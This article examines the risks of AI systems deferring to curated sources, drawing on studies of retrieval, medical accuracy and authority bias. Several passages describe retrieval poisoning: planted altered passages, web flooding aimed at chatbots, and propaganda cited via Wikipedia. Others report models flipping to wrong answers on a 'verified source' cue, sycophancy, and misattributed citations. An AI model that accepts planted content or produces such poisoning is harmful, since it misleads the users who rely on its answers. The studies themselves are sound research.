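# Risks of AI systems that defer to a single curated source of truth

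## What does it mean for an AI system to defer to a curated source?

Many AI systems look up documents before they answer a question. Some search the open web, while others consult a curated source, which is a body of documents or a list of approved publishers that someone has selected or checked for reliability. The curator is whoever decides what the source contains, whether a person, a community, a company or a government. Deference means accepting a claim because of who made it, even against one's own evidence.

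Developers have reason to vet what their systems read, because the systems can repeat falsehoods they find. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, cites this as a case where looking things up, which usually makes answers more accurate, introduced a falsehood.

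### From question to answer

Suppose someone in Reykjavík asks an AI assistant about the Maastricht criteria, the conditions on inflation, public debt and so on that a country must meet before it adopts the euro. The assistant belongs to Evrópuvefur, an information service on the European Union that the University of Iceland runs with state funding. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson et al., 2026) evaluated the assistant before its launch, as Iceland prepared for a referendum on whether to resume talks on joining the EU. In one of its two modes, the assistant may consult only the service's own archive of about 670 articles, which experts wrote and editors approved between 2011 and 2013 and which nobody has updated since.

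This mode uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents relevant to a question and a language model writes its answer from them. The system indexes the documents before anyone asks a question. To do this, an embedding model turns the text of every article into a long list of numbers (a vector), so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. In the form common today, according to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), developers first split the documents into chunks and then store the vectors in a database.

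When the question about Maastricht arrives, the embedding model converts it into a vector too, and the software retrieves the articles whose vectors are closest. The language model takes no part in this step. The software then numbers the articles and adds them to the prompt, the text the model reads before it writes, along with the question and the developers' standing instructions. At Evrópuvefur, those instructions require the model to base its answer on the articles, invent nothing, and write about 150 to 400 words. Finally, the model cites the articles it used with numbered links that the reader can open.

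Evrópuvefur's archive has a good article on the Maastricht criteria but nothing on the date of a referendum in 2026. Retrieval always returns the closest articles, so the model has to recognise when they do not contain the answer. The developers instructed it to say so, and it usually did. A stock phrase about insufficient information appeared in 70% of the archive-only answers.

In a newer variant, agentic RAG, the model chooses its own queries and calls a search engine or database as a tool. Evrópuvefur's other mode works this way, searching the open web.

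The name RAG goes back to Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their curated source was a single copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, which they cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. For a question x, a possible answer y and a retrieved passage z, their simpler model computes

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the handful of passages that the retriever ranks highest. The factor p(z | x) is the weight of a passage, which rises with the similarity between its vector and the question's. The factor p(y | x, z) is the probability that the language model gives answer y after reading that passage. No term in the formula stands for whether the passage is true. If the system is to favour reliable sources, somebody has to build that in.

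Lewis and colleagues tested how closely the model's answers followed its source by swapping the index. They listed 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked the same model who held each one. With the 2016 Wikipedia it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 Wikipedia 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the years did not match, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. Updating answers this way is far cheaper than retraining a model, but it also means that whoever controls the index controls most of the answers. Lewis and colleagues conceded that Wikipedia, or any other such source, "will probably never be entirely factual and completely devoid of bias".

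### Where vetting enters

The earliest point at which a system can be restricted to a curated source is its index. Evrópuvefur's editors had approved every article before it reached the software. A commercial example in medicine is *UpToDate Expert AI*, an assistant for the clinical reference work UpToDate. Its publisher, Wolters Kluwer, states on the product page that it "draws only from UpToDate content" and links each answer to the topics behind it.

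An AI system can apply a list of approved sources when it searches the web. According to its documentation, Anthropic's *web search tool* lets a developer list allowed domains and then returns results only from those domains. A developer can instead list domains to block. In both cases, pages from excluded domains never reach the model.

Weighting sources in the ranking is a softer form of deference. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies each document's similarity score by a reliability score for its type: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government pages, 0.75 for established news, and 0.50 for blogs. A blog post with a similarity of 0.90 then scores 0.45 and ranks below a journal article with a similarity of 0.60, which scores 0.57. The researchers assumed these weights rather than learning them from data.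 In their small test on 120 health documents, the share of deliberately misleading texts among the top five results fell only from 32% to 28%. The scheme also relies on each document's label, so a false page that passes for peer-reviewed gets the high weight.

Instead of judging publishers themselves, developers can license reliability ratings from a company such as NewsGuard, which scores news sites, or borrow a published classification. Evrópuvefur borrowed one for its web-search mode. Its prompt listed domains the model should prefer over blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites, but nothing enforced the list. Einarsson and colleagues ran 287 questions with the list in the prompt and again without it. Listed domains received 21% of citations with the list and 12% without it, so even with the list, about four in five citations went to other domains. This kind of instruction is a weak form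 of vetting, at least for the model they used, Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Vetting can also enter through training, where it is hardest to see from outside. If search results are mostly right, a developer who rewards a model for answering correctly from them may also be rewarding it for believing them. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared fifteen systems, including four search agents trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The researchers gave each system questions it had answered correctly without documents, along with a passage in which they had altered one statement to support a wrong answer. On a set of trivia questions, the search agents adopted the planted answer about 38% of the time, even though their instructions let them rely on their own knowledge. The rate was about 10% for seven leading commercial models and 24% for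 four small open ones. The groups differ in more than their training, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Three strengths of deference

Developers can mean quite different things when they say that a system relies on a trusted source.

In the mildest form of deference, the system prefers the curated source but still considers others, and can choose them if they fit the question better. Evrópuvefur's list of domains works this way, as do ranking weights.

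A stricter arrangement lets the system read only the curated source, as with Evrópuvefur's archive mode and UpToDate Expert AI. The model can still draw on what it learned in training. The 2020 system answered 11.8% of one set of questions correctly when none of its retrieved passages contained the answer, using its training or clues in the text. The restriction also doesn't determine what the system does when the source contradicts something the model learned in training. This is one kind of knowledge conflict, and the other is a disagreement between two retrieved documents.

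In its strongest form, deference means following the source even when other evidence contradicts it. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a "Strict" prompt, which made the documents the primary source of truth even when they appeared mistaken, and a "Soft" prompt, which allowed the model's own knowledge to prevail. In one case, a model that had correctly answered "Tomb Raider" kept its answer under Soft but switched to the planted answer, "Uncharted", under Strict. All fifteen systems adopted planted errors more often under Strict. GPT-5.6, a model from OpenAI, did so on about 8% of the trivia questions under Soft and 20% under Strict, so even an explicit instruction to defer did not produce complete deference.

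Only this last arrangement is deference in the full sense, where the system accepts a claim against its own evidence. This can happen whether or not the system's sources are restricted. For example, a developer could give an assistant access to the whole web and still have it follow one encyclopedia whenever sources disagree.

### Why people depend on testimony at all

Deference is not in itself a defect. The philosopher Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, observed that he believed that smoking causes lung cancer, and many other things, without having the evidence for them. No one can gather the evidence for everything they believe, and often they could not understand it. But a layperson can have good reason to think that an expert has good reasons. Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, collecting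 the data perhaps another 50, and one of the five groups that analysed the data spent about 60 more on its share. Many of the 99 would not know how a given number in the paper was obtained. Since even the physicists depend on one another's word, Hardwig argued that a layperson who insists on thinking everything through alone will end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than one who defers.

Hardwig also drew the stronger conclusion that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for the expert's claim. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (Almassi, 2007) accepts that laypeople depend on experts but rejects this conclusion. If an expert's word counts as evidence, other evidence can outweigh it, and a system that merely prefers a source treats that source in roughly this way.

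Hardwig accepted that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer when an expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, will not admit a mistake, or is covering for colleagues. But it is hard for a layperson to find this out, because checking one expert means relying on others, as Hardwig admitted. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same dependence and points out that AI systems now stand between people and the experts, sometimes with further AI systems behind them. A reader of Evrópuvefur trusts the university, which trusts its editors, who trusted 87 contributors, and a language model now words the answers. The model's instructions cover what to do when the archive lacks an answer, but not what to do when an article is wrong.

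### Fifty publishers, one approver

Using an approved list means relying on one expert to vet others, and the number of names on the list can be misleading. Evrópuvefur's list for web search had 97 domains, including EU institutions, Icelandic ministries, foreign parliaments, the International Monetary Fund and Reuters. All 97 were included because one project, esbvaktin.is, built by a doctoral student at the University of Iceland, had classified them as "high confidence".

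Using many publishers protects against a mistake by any one of them, since the others may contradict it, but not against a mistake in choosing them. A system that cites fifty publishers therefore still has a single point of failure if one body approved them all. The list left out RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and its most widely used news source. Under reputable news outlets, it included the Irish branch of a movement that promotes European integration, an odd choice for a service that has to be even-handed about the EU. The omission of RÚV did little damage because the prompt only asked the model to prefer the list. In the comparison by Einarsson and colleagues, the model cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. If the developers had enforced the list as a hard filter, no answer could have cited RÚV.

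The curating body can fail honestly or dishonestly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* raises the same worry about any speaker, who can be mistaken or lie. Curator error is an honest mistake or omission. For example, reviewers examined 262 answers based only on Evrópuvefur's ageing archive and found an outdated source in 16 of them.

Capture occurs when a group, an owner or a government controls a curator and bends its content to their own ends. Iceland's foreign ministry funds Evrópuvefur, which is editorially independent. If a future minister made the money conditional on removing articles that hurt the government's case, that would be capture. An assistant that defers to the site would still cite the remaining articles accurately, and a reader who followed every link would find nothing wrong. Wikipedia, which has volunteer editors, and Grokipedia,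 which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in 2025, could be captured in different ways.

An epistemic monoculture is a state in which many people or systems form their beliefs from the same source or by the same method. It can exist even when the source is entirely right, but the danger shows only when the source is wrong. Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer jumps into the AI market* reported that UpToDate has more than 3 million clinician users at thousands of hospitals. If one of its articles gave a wrong dose, doctors in different cities who asked UpToDate Expert AI about the drug could all receive the same wrong figure, which would be a correlated error. A colleague's second opinion might repeat the error if the colleague had asked the same system.

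## How much more accurate are AI answers drawn from vetted sources?

A language model with no documents to consult answers from what it learned in training, and when that runs out it often guesses. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra, a leading model from OpenAI, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly in AA-Omniscience. This is a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. On its page for the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the firm calls this figure the hallucination rate and defines it as

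hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

The 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, not among all questions. At this rate, a model that answered 60 questions in 100 correctly would give about 24 wrong answers and would decline or only partly answer the other 16. Models that get the same share of questions right can have different rates. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the test, found that GPT-5 and Grok 4 both got 39% of the questions right but had hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. GPT-5 therefore gave a wrong answer to about half of all the questions, and Grok 4 to about two in five.

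Some current models guess far less. Artificial Analysis puts the rate at 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. But a model can keep its rate low by declining to answer, which avoids a false answer but doesn't give the user the right one. A good source could supply it. Most careful experiments on how often sources help in this way are in medicine, where researchers can check answers against published guidelines.

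### One set of questions, several kinds of source

Neurologists in Düsseldorf have asked a long series of AI systems the same 130 questions. In *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support* (2025), Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki based the questions on 13 guidelines of the American Academy of Neurology (AAN). They picked five clinical points from each guideline and wrote one factual question and one patient case about each. Every system answered every question four times. Two neurologists, who did not know which system they were grading, marked each answer as correct, inaccurate (incomplete or with minor errors) or wrong (including dangerous advice).

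Without retrieval, 60% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o were correct and 12% were wrong. With RAG over the 13 guidelines, 87% were correct and 4% were wrong. A system that searched the open web gave 67% correct and 11% wrong answers, but it ran on a different model (Llama 3.1), which could explain part of the gap between it and the guideline-based system.

The group's next experiment removed that difficulty. In *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025) tested three versions of Sonar, the model behind the AI search service Perplexity. They ran each version once with access to the whole web and once with access to only the AAN's website and that of its journals. A single setting turns on this hard domain filter. They also tested OpenEvidence, a tool for health professionals that searches only biomedical literature.

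The filter made all three versions of Sonar more accurate. The cheapest improved the most, from 60% correct to 78%, and the other two gained about eight percentage points each. The filter also cut the cheapest version's wrong answers by about a third. In the two stronger versions, the share of wrong answers hardly changed, so the gain came from turning incomplete or slightly mistaken answers into correct ones.

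The citations may explain why the weakest model benefited most. When its answer cited at least one news site, blog or general health portal, the odds of a higher grade were half as high as when it cited none. For the strongest model, the kind of source cited made no significant difference. Weaker models may benefit more from having poor pages removed beforehand because they are worse at discounting them after reading them.

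Kirschner, Epping and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology*, later tested Prof. Valmed on the same questions. This chatbot draws on a proprietary database of vetted medical documents and carries the CE mark, which indicates that it meets EU rules for medical devices. It did about as well as the cheapest Sonar with the filter. It also refused to answer three questions, all about diagnosing brain death, which no other system in the series had done.

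| System | What it could consult | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Nothing | 60% |
| GPT-4o | The 13 guidelines | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 with search | Open web | 67% |
| Sonar | Open web | 60% |
| Sonar | AAN and its journals | 78% |
| Sonar-Pro | Open web | 80% |
| Sonar-Pro | AAN and its journals | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | Open web | 81% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | AAN and its journals | 89% |
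| OpenEvidence | Biomedical literature | 82% |
| Prof. Valmed | Proprietary medical database | 76% |

These systems date from 2024 and 2025, and current models have more built-in knowledge, but newer work finds a similar effect. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, asked five models 50 questions about mouth cancer, with and without passages from the German guideline on the disease. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the answers against the guideline without being told which had used it. It counted a hallucination whenever an answer contradicted the guideline or established knowledge, or made up specifics. The share of answers with a hallucination fell from 42% to 4%. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were the strongest of the five, and even GPT-5's share fell from 28% to 4%. Overall accuracy rose by an average of 0.64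 points on a five-point scale, though the rise was too small to be statistically significant for GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V3.2.

The fall in hallucinations is impressive, but the starting figure of 42% depends heavily on the grader. In an earlier round, three oral surgery specialists found hallucinations in only 1.3% of the answers that one model, Mistral Small 3.2, gave without the guideline, while Claude found them in 36%. When the specialists graded again, their overall rate came close to Claude's. But by then they could tell 98.5% of the time which answers had used the guideline, even after the researchers removed the citations, so their grading was no longer blind. Vollmer and colleagues therefore gave the human ratings only a supporting role.

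### Correct according to whom?

In all of these experiments, the answer key came from the same body as the vetted source. A neurology answer counted as correct if it agreed with the AAN, and the filter sent the model to the AAN's website, which gave it an advantage over systems without the filter. The researchers measured agreement with a guideline, so a system that repeated a mistake in the guideline would score a point.

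The objection is weaker in medicine than it would be elsewhere, because guidelines condense a large body of evidence and a doctor who asks for the current recommendation wants to know what the guideline says. Masanneck and colleagues also point out that half their questions were patient cases, which a model could not answer by matching words. OpenEvidence, which draws on a much wider collection, also did well. Still, the researchers suggest a better test, which would keep the American questions but restrict the search to European guidelines.

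Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues at Google (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, used BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference with a US and an international edition. They found 731 points on which the editions recommend different things, and wrote two versions of a patient case for each, one set in the US and one abroad. All seven Gemini models they tested scored lower with the edition for the wrong region than with no source at all, even though the same professional editors produce both editions. Some of the benefit of a vetted source in such experiments therefore comes from a match between the source and the answer key, and a hospital that picks a reputable reference written for another country's patients could lose accuracy.

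The main part of the Google study covers 3,200 patient cases, which a model wrote from the US edition. Another model graded each care plan, and its grades agreed with physicians' on 89% of a sample of 200. Open web search raised the share of plans that followed the reference by only 0.8 percentage points on average, while access to the vetted reference raised it much more. Gemini 3.8 Flash followed the reference in 83.1% of cases from memory, 87.0% when it could choose one article to read from a list of 354 titles, and 96.2% when the researchers gave it the relevant extract. The extract thus eliminated more than three-quarters of the departures from the reference that the model made when answering from memory.

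The researchers suggest that search probably added little because the models already knew standard American practice. But on 630 cases about recommendations that BMJ had revised since December 2025, web search added 4.6 points and the revised article added 15. With the old version of the article, every model scored lower than it did unaided. So a vetted source helps most with new information, as long as somebody keeps it up to date.

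### When documents make answers worse

A system that searches only vetted documents can still miss the right one. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, gave 200 medical questions to GPT-4o and a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. Half the questions came from patients and half resembled those in the US medical licensing exam. For each question, the system fetched 16 passages from a mixed collection of medical texts. Eighteen medical experts then judged the passages, citations and answers, making 80,482 annotations.

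Only 22% of the retrieved passages contained anything a good answer needed, and for 31% of the questions, none did. A search on whether poison ivy is contagious returned passages about Poison Ivy, the comic-book character, and the small model used them in its answer. The experts judged 62% of GPT-4o's answers factual with retrieval, down from 68% without it. When the search missed the evidence for an essential fact, both models omitted that fact more often than they had with no documents.

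A newer and stronger model, GPT-5.4, did even worse with ordinary retrieval, which lowered its score by 5 percentage points on 1,278 published cases from the medical journal *JAMA*. The researchers then had the models reason about each case before searching, which produced better queries, and added a filter trained on the experts' judgments to discard irrelevant passages. With these changes, the small Llama model scored 5 points higher on the *JAMA* cases than it had unaided. GPT-5.4 regained most of the lost points but still finished one point below its unaided score.

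Kim and colleagues think that strong models already contain most of the information in a general medical collection, so extra passages add little and can still mislead. They do not conclude that documents are useless to such models. Their test questions covered established knowledge and published cases, but a hospital's own protocols, a patient's records or last month's guideline cannot be in any model's training data.

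These results seem to contradict the ones from neurology, but the neurologists wrote their questions from the same guidelines the system would search, so the answer was always there. The collection in Kim and colleagues' study was not guaranteed to contain the answers to their questions. Even when a collection holds the answer, the system may miss it. In the Google study, Gemini 3.8 Flash could pick up to five articles from the list of titles. It picked the right one in 97% of the cases about treatment, where the illness was usually known, but in only 56% of the cases where it still had to work out what the patient had. Somebody who asks a vague question because they don't yet know what is wrong will get less from a vetted library than somebody who knows what to look up.

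The choice of documents also matters, and the narrowest collection is not always the best. *Demo: Guide-RAG* (DiGiacomo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared collections for answering doctors' questions about long COVID, where the evidence is still unsettled. One collection held a single consensus guideline, another added three systematic reviews to it, and a third was PubMed, a database of more than 39 million biomedical citations. The guideline with the three reviews did best overall, winning between 57.5% and 65% of its pairings with the others. However, GPT-4o was the only judge, and there were only 20 questions, so a 60% win rate means 12 wins, which could easily be luck.

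A large collection of sources can lead to bad advice even if it is made up of scientific papers. In one answer drawn from PubMed, the system recommended exercise training for long COVID, based on a review that had borrowed the idea from other diseases. Specialists warn that standard exercise programmes can make long COVID worse. When the system drew on the guideline and the reviews, it said that any activity had to be tailored to the patient.

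Kim and colleagues also found that a broader range of sources helped. In their tests on the two Llama models, only the full mixed collection improved results on every type of question. On the *JAMA* cases, using only Wikipedia or only medical reference works lowered accuracy.

### What the open web lets in

Peer-reviewed papers may be irrelevant or badly applied, but few are written to deceive. Open web search also reaches publishers who intend to deceive. The Pravda network, for example, is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Some of these sites have very few readers, and The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation,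 warned that the network appeared to be targeting chatbots rather than people.

The following month the ratings company NewsGuard published an audit of ten leading chatbots. It tested them on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods 33% of the time. NewsGuard chose those stories because the network was pushing them, so the figure does not estimate how often chatbots repeat Russian propaganda in response to ordinary questions about the news.

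Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran their own audit and disputed what such results mean. "Grooming" means flooding the web with text so that models will absorb it, and a data void is a topic on which reliable outlets have published little or nothing. In their tests, chatbots rarely cited Kremlin-linked sites and agreed with the false claims even less often. Almost all of the few references to Pravda sites came in reply to narrow questions about details that closely matched a Pravda story and that mainstream outlets had not covered. They concluded that the chatbots mostly used these sites because little else was available, though they allowed that someone might create data voids on purpose. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, considers some of these failures accidental and attributes others to deliberate attempts to corrupt the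 systems.

The gap explanation fits how retrieval works, because if only one network has written about an invented event, its pages will be the closest match. A list of approved domains would keep those pages out, whether they were there by design or by accident. It would also stop most attempts to plant documents that steer a system's answer to a particular question, since the attacker would first have to get into an approved source. But if no approved publisher has covered the story, a list cannot fill the gap, and the best a restricted system can do is report that it found no coverage, as Evrópuvefur's assistant usually did.

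Vetted sources can also take in material from the open web. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes an investigation with the Finnish company CheckFirst that found Wikipedia articles citing Pravda sites. An assistant that read only Wikipedia could repeat a claim from the network, and the reader would see a link to Wikipedia rather than to the Pravda site.

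### Errors between the source and the answer

A system can also misreport a reliable article. In a BBC study of how AI assistants handled the news, published in February 2025, almost a fifth of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors, according to the German public broadcaster DW. Better vetting would not have prevented those errors, since most approved lists would include the BBC.

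The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then repeated the exercise with the BBC on a larger scale. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), 22 broadcasters from 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages with common news questions, such as whether Donald Trump could run for a third term. Journalists checked about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

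*Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, an article on the trade site Journalism.co.uk, reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Serious sourcing problems affected 31%, and 20% had major accuracy errors, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. In the BBC's earlier study, more than half of all answers had significant problems, so results had improved somewhat in eight months.

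Vetting would have prevented only some of these errors. A restricted search can keep out an unreliable site, and a well-kept collection can replace an outdated page. Neither stops a model from altering a quotation or crediting a statement to an article that does not contain it. The published totals do not separate these two kinds of error, so the audit cannot be used to estimate how much an approved list would have lowered the 45%. The audit also tested the assistants of 2025, which are now several model generations old. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

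The medical experiments better show which errors remain when the source is good. When GPT-4o could use the 13 neurology guidelines, 14% of its answers still contained at least one reference that was partly or wholly made up, down from 42% without them. Masanneck and colleagues describe one system that found the right guideline but did not mention that the treatment it recommended was off-label, meaning that regulators had not approved the drug for that use. Another replied that the guideline "looks good" and never answered the question. Even when given the right extract, Gemini 3.8 Flash departed from the BMJ reference in almost 4% of cases, sometimes because it relied on a striking symptom when the text set a numerical threshold.

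Misattribution is harder to spot when the cited work exists. In the study by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a real paper. Participants in that paper's research took 400 mg to show how the body processes the drug, and the research did not examine whether the dose was safe. Fewer than half of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited in Kim and colleagues' study contained anything the answer needed. In a later test of the small Llama model on *JAMA* cases, the experts judged 36% of the cited passages irrelevant, even with the filter for irrelevant passages in place.

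## Does a model notice when its trusted source is wrong?

A system that reports its source faithfully will also repeat the source's mistakes, unless the model uses what it learned in training to reject them. Researchers can test this only with questions the model already answers correctly, because otherwise it has no correct answer to compare with the source's. The leading commercial models in Zhou and colleagues' test resisted most planted errors, but models can accept errors far more often when the prompt also describes the source as reliable.

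### A note from "the verified source"

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave eight models trivia questions in three versions. The neutral version contained a question and two possible answers, and asked for a reply of one short sentence. The second added the note "According to the verified source, the answer is", followed by the correct answer. The third used the same note with the wrong answer. The prompts did not identify the source or who had verified it.

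The researchers then took only the questions that a model had answered correctly in the neutral version and calculated the flip rate, which is how often the model switched to the wrong answer when the note endorsed it. Leaving out questions the model would have got wrong anyway keeps ignorance from being counted as deference.

| Model | Wrong answers, no note | Wrong answers, misleading note | Flip rate |
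|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 9% | 89% | 88% |
| OLMo-3.1 | 53% | 91% | 83% |
| OLMo-2 | 18% | 66% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS | 23% | 72% | 65% |
| Gemma-4 | 10% | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5 | 25% | 50% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 49% | 45% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3% | 3% | 1% |

These were fairly well-known facts. Qwen3.5 answered that the third colour of the Hungarian flag, along with red and white, is green, but changed its answer to blue when given the note.

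Gemini-3.1-Pro hardly reacted to the note. Kumar and Chopra treat this as a real difference between models, since the same prompts worked on the other seven. Their software could interpret only 77% of Gemini's replies, compared with more than 90% for every other model. But that share was the same with and without the note, so the unreadable replies are unlikely to hide a reaction to it.

The wording of the note strongly affected how often the models flipped. The researchers kept the wrong answer fixed and varied the endorsement, from "One source suggests the answer might be" through "It is strongly suggested that the answer is" to the verified source. In all five open models, the hedged wording caused the fewest flips and the verified source the most. Gemma-4 gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time after the hedged note, 21% after the assertive one and 67% after the verified-source one.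 These wordings differ in certainty as well as authority, so the experiment does not fully separate the two effects. Still, "strongly suggested" already sounds certain, and most of Gemma's increase came between that wording and the verified source.

### Sources and users

Developers have worked to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user asserts. To test whether models that resist users also resist sources, Kumar and Chopra replaced the note with a user who claimed to be a domain expert and "pretty sure" of the same wrong answer. The verified source raised Grok-4.20's share of wrong answers by 80 percentage points, while the user's claim raised it by less than one. For GPT-5.4, the source added 35 points, and the user's claim slightly lowered the share. Qwen3.5 and OLMo-2 responded about equally to both. "Pretty sure" is weaker than "verified", which may explain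 part of the gap, but the results show that a model can resist a confident user and still defer to a note.

The researchers also looked for the difference inside the models. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Averaging the activations over many prompts with the misleading note, and subtracting the average for neutral prompts, gives a direction v (scaled to length 1) that represents the effect of the source's endorsement. The same procedure with the user's claim gives a second direction. One can then remove a direction from the activations h while the model is working:

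h′ = h − (h · v) v

Deferring to sources and agreeing with users appear to be at least partly separate inside the model. In Qwen3.5, removing the source direction cut agreement with a wrong source by 70 points and with a wrong user by 17. Removing the user direction cut agreement with a wrong source by 11 points and with a wrong user by 42. GPT-OSS showed the same pattern.

The two directions are less separate in OLMo-3.1, the third model. Removing its user direction left deference to sources unchanged, but removing its source direction cut agreement with users by 37 points, slightly more than removing the user direction did. The researchers drew no conclusion about OLMo-2, because removing a direction for its general assistant persona reduced deference to sources just as much.

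A second test supports the distinction in all three models. The source and user directions are almost the same, perhaps because both mostly reflect that somebody has endorsed an answer. Kumar and Chopra therefore isolated the part that differs and shifted it from "source" towards "user" without changing the prompt. This closed 55% to 61% of the gap between the models' responses to a source and their responses to a user.

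Training a model to resist its users may do little to reduce its deference to documents, so developers need to test for both. Removing a direction can also reduce deference, but the effect varies by model. Removing a related direction for authority in general reduced agreement with wrong sources on trivia from 43% to 5% in Qwen3.5, from 83% to 53% in OLMo-2 and from 60% to 44% in GPT-OSS, but barely changed it in Gemma-4. Tests of mathematics and general knowledge detected no loss of ability, though they were too small to rule out a drop of several points. The researchers did not test whether the treated models could still learn from a correct source. That test matters because a model that ignored all its sources would never agree with a wrong one, but would be useless for retrieval.

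### Rank and confidence

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested whether models respond to the rank of a person endorsing an answer. They gave eleven open models multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine. After each question, a line stated that a person of a certain rank thought the answer was, for example, B. For medicine, the ranks were first-year student, third-year student, chief resident and board-certified physician. Each endorsed a correct answer in one version of the prompt and a wrong one in another. The line never gave a reason, so any difference in how models responded to the endorsers had to come from the stated rank.

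The clearest case is a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which got 54% of one set of medical questions right without help. When a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer, the model's accuracy fell by 2 percentage points. The drop was 3 points for a third-year student, 9 for a chief resident and 36 for a physician.

The physician's mistakes also made the model more confident. The researchers measured confidence by entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on one option and high when it spreads it out:

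H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the answer options. A first-year student's wrong endorsement raised DeepSeek-R1's entropy by 0.13, so the model became less certain. The physician's lowered it by 0.26, although about four in five of the model's answers were now wrong. Someone who took the model's confidence as a guide would have trusted it most when it was misled by the most senior person.

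One exception to the pattern is Qwen-2.5-14B, which did better on the algebra questions with a wrong endorsement than with none, whatever the endorser's rank. Deference cannot explain that, though the extra line may have helped the model handle the format. Even so, the improvement shrank from 19 points when the endorser was a high-school student to 11 when it was a professor.

Mammen and colleagues also report that reasoning models were no safer than others. However, they read each answer directly from the probabilities of the option letters and did not let the models write anything. The experiment therefore does not show whether a model would catch the mistake if it could work through the problem first.

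Their method resembles Kumar and Chopra's, but they derived the direction from writing style. They took correct answers to about 30 questions per field, each written once in an expert's style and once in a beginner's, with no professional titles attached. Subtracting the difference between the two styles moved accuracy back towards normal when a physician endorsed a wrong answer. The models therefore appear to associate an expert's title with expert writing. If so, a false document might gain some of the same trust just by sounding professional.

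### When two documents disagree

In the experiments above, a source contradicted what the model had learned. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied conflicts between two documents in *Whose Facts Win?*. They held the content fixed to measure source preference, a model's tendency to favour a claim because of the source named beside it. They used facts about fictional people, buildings and companies so that the model could not rely on its training. They attributed these facts to made-up newspapers, government agencies, social media accounts and private individuals.

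A model saw two tables about the same fictional person that differed in one fact, such as nationality, and had to choose answer A or answer B. In the first round (C), the tables had no sources. In the second (C′), table A came from one source and table B from another. The source preference for that pair is

SP = P(A | C′) − P(A | C)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 50% without sources, and 62% when A is attributed to a government agency and B to a newspaper. Its preference for the agency is the difference, 12 percentage points. Subtracting the 50% removes any preference the model already had for one of the facts. The researchers also showed each of their 7,440 pairs in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first table.

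Overall, 13 open models favoured government sources most, then newspapers, with individuals and social media accounts last. Eleven of the 13 favoured both government and newspapers over both individuals and social media accounts. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Neither table in the comparison was true, so these results show which sources the models prefer, not how often that preference leads them into error.

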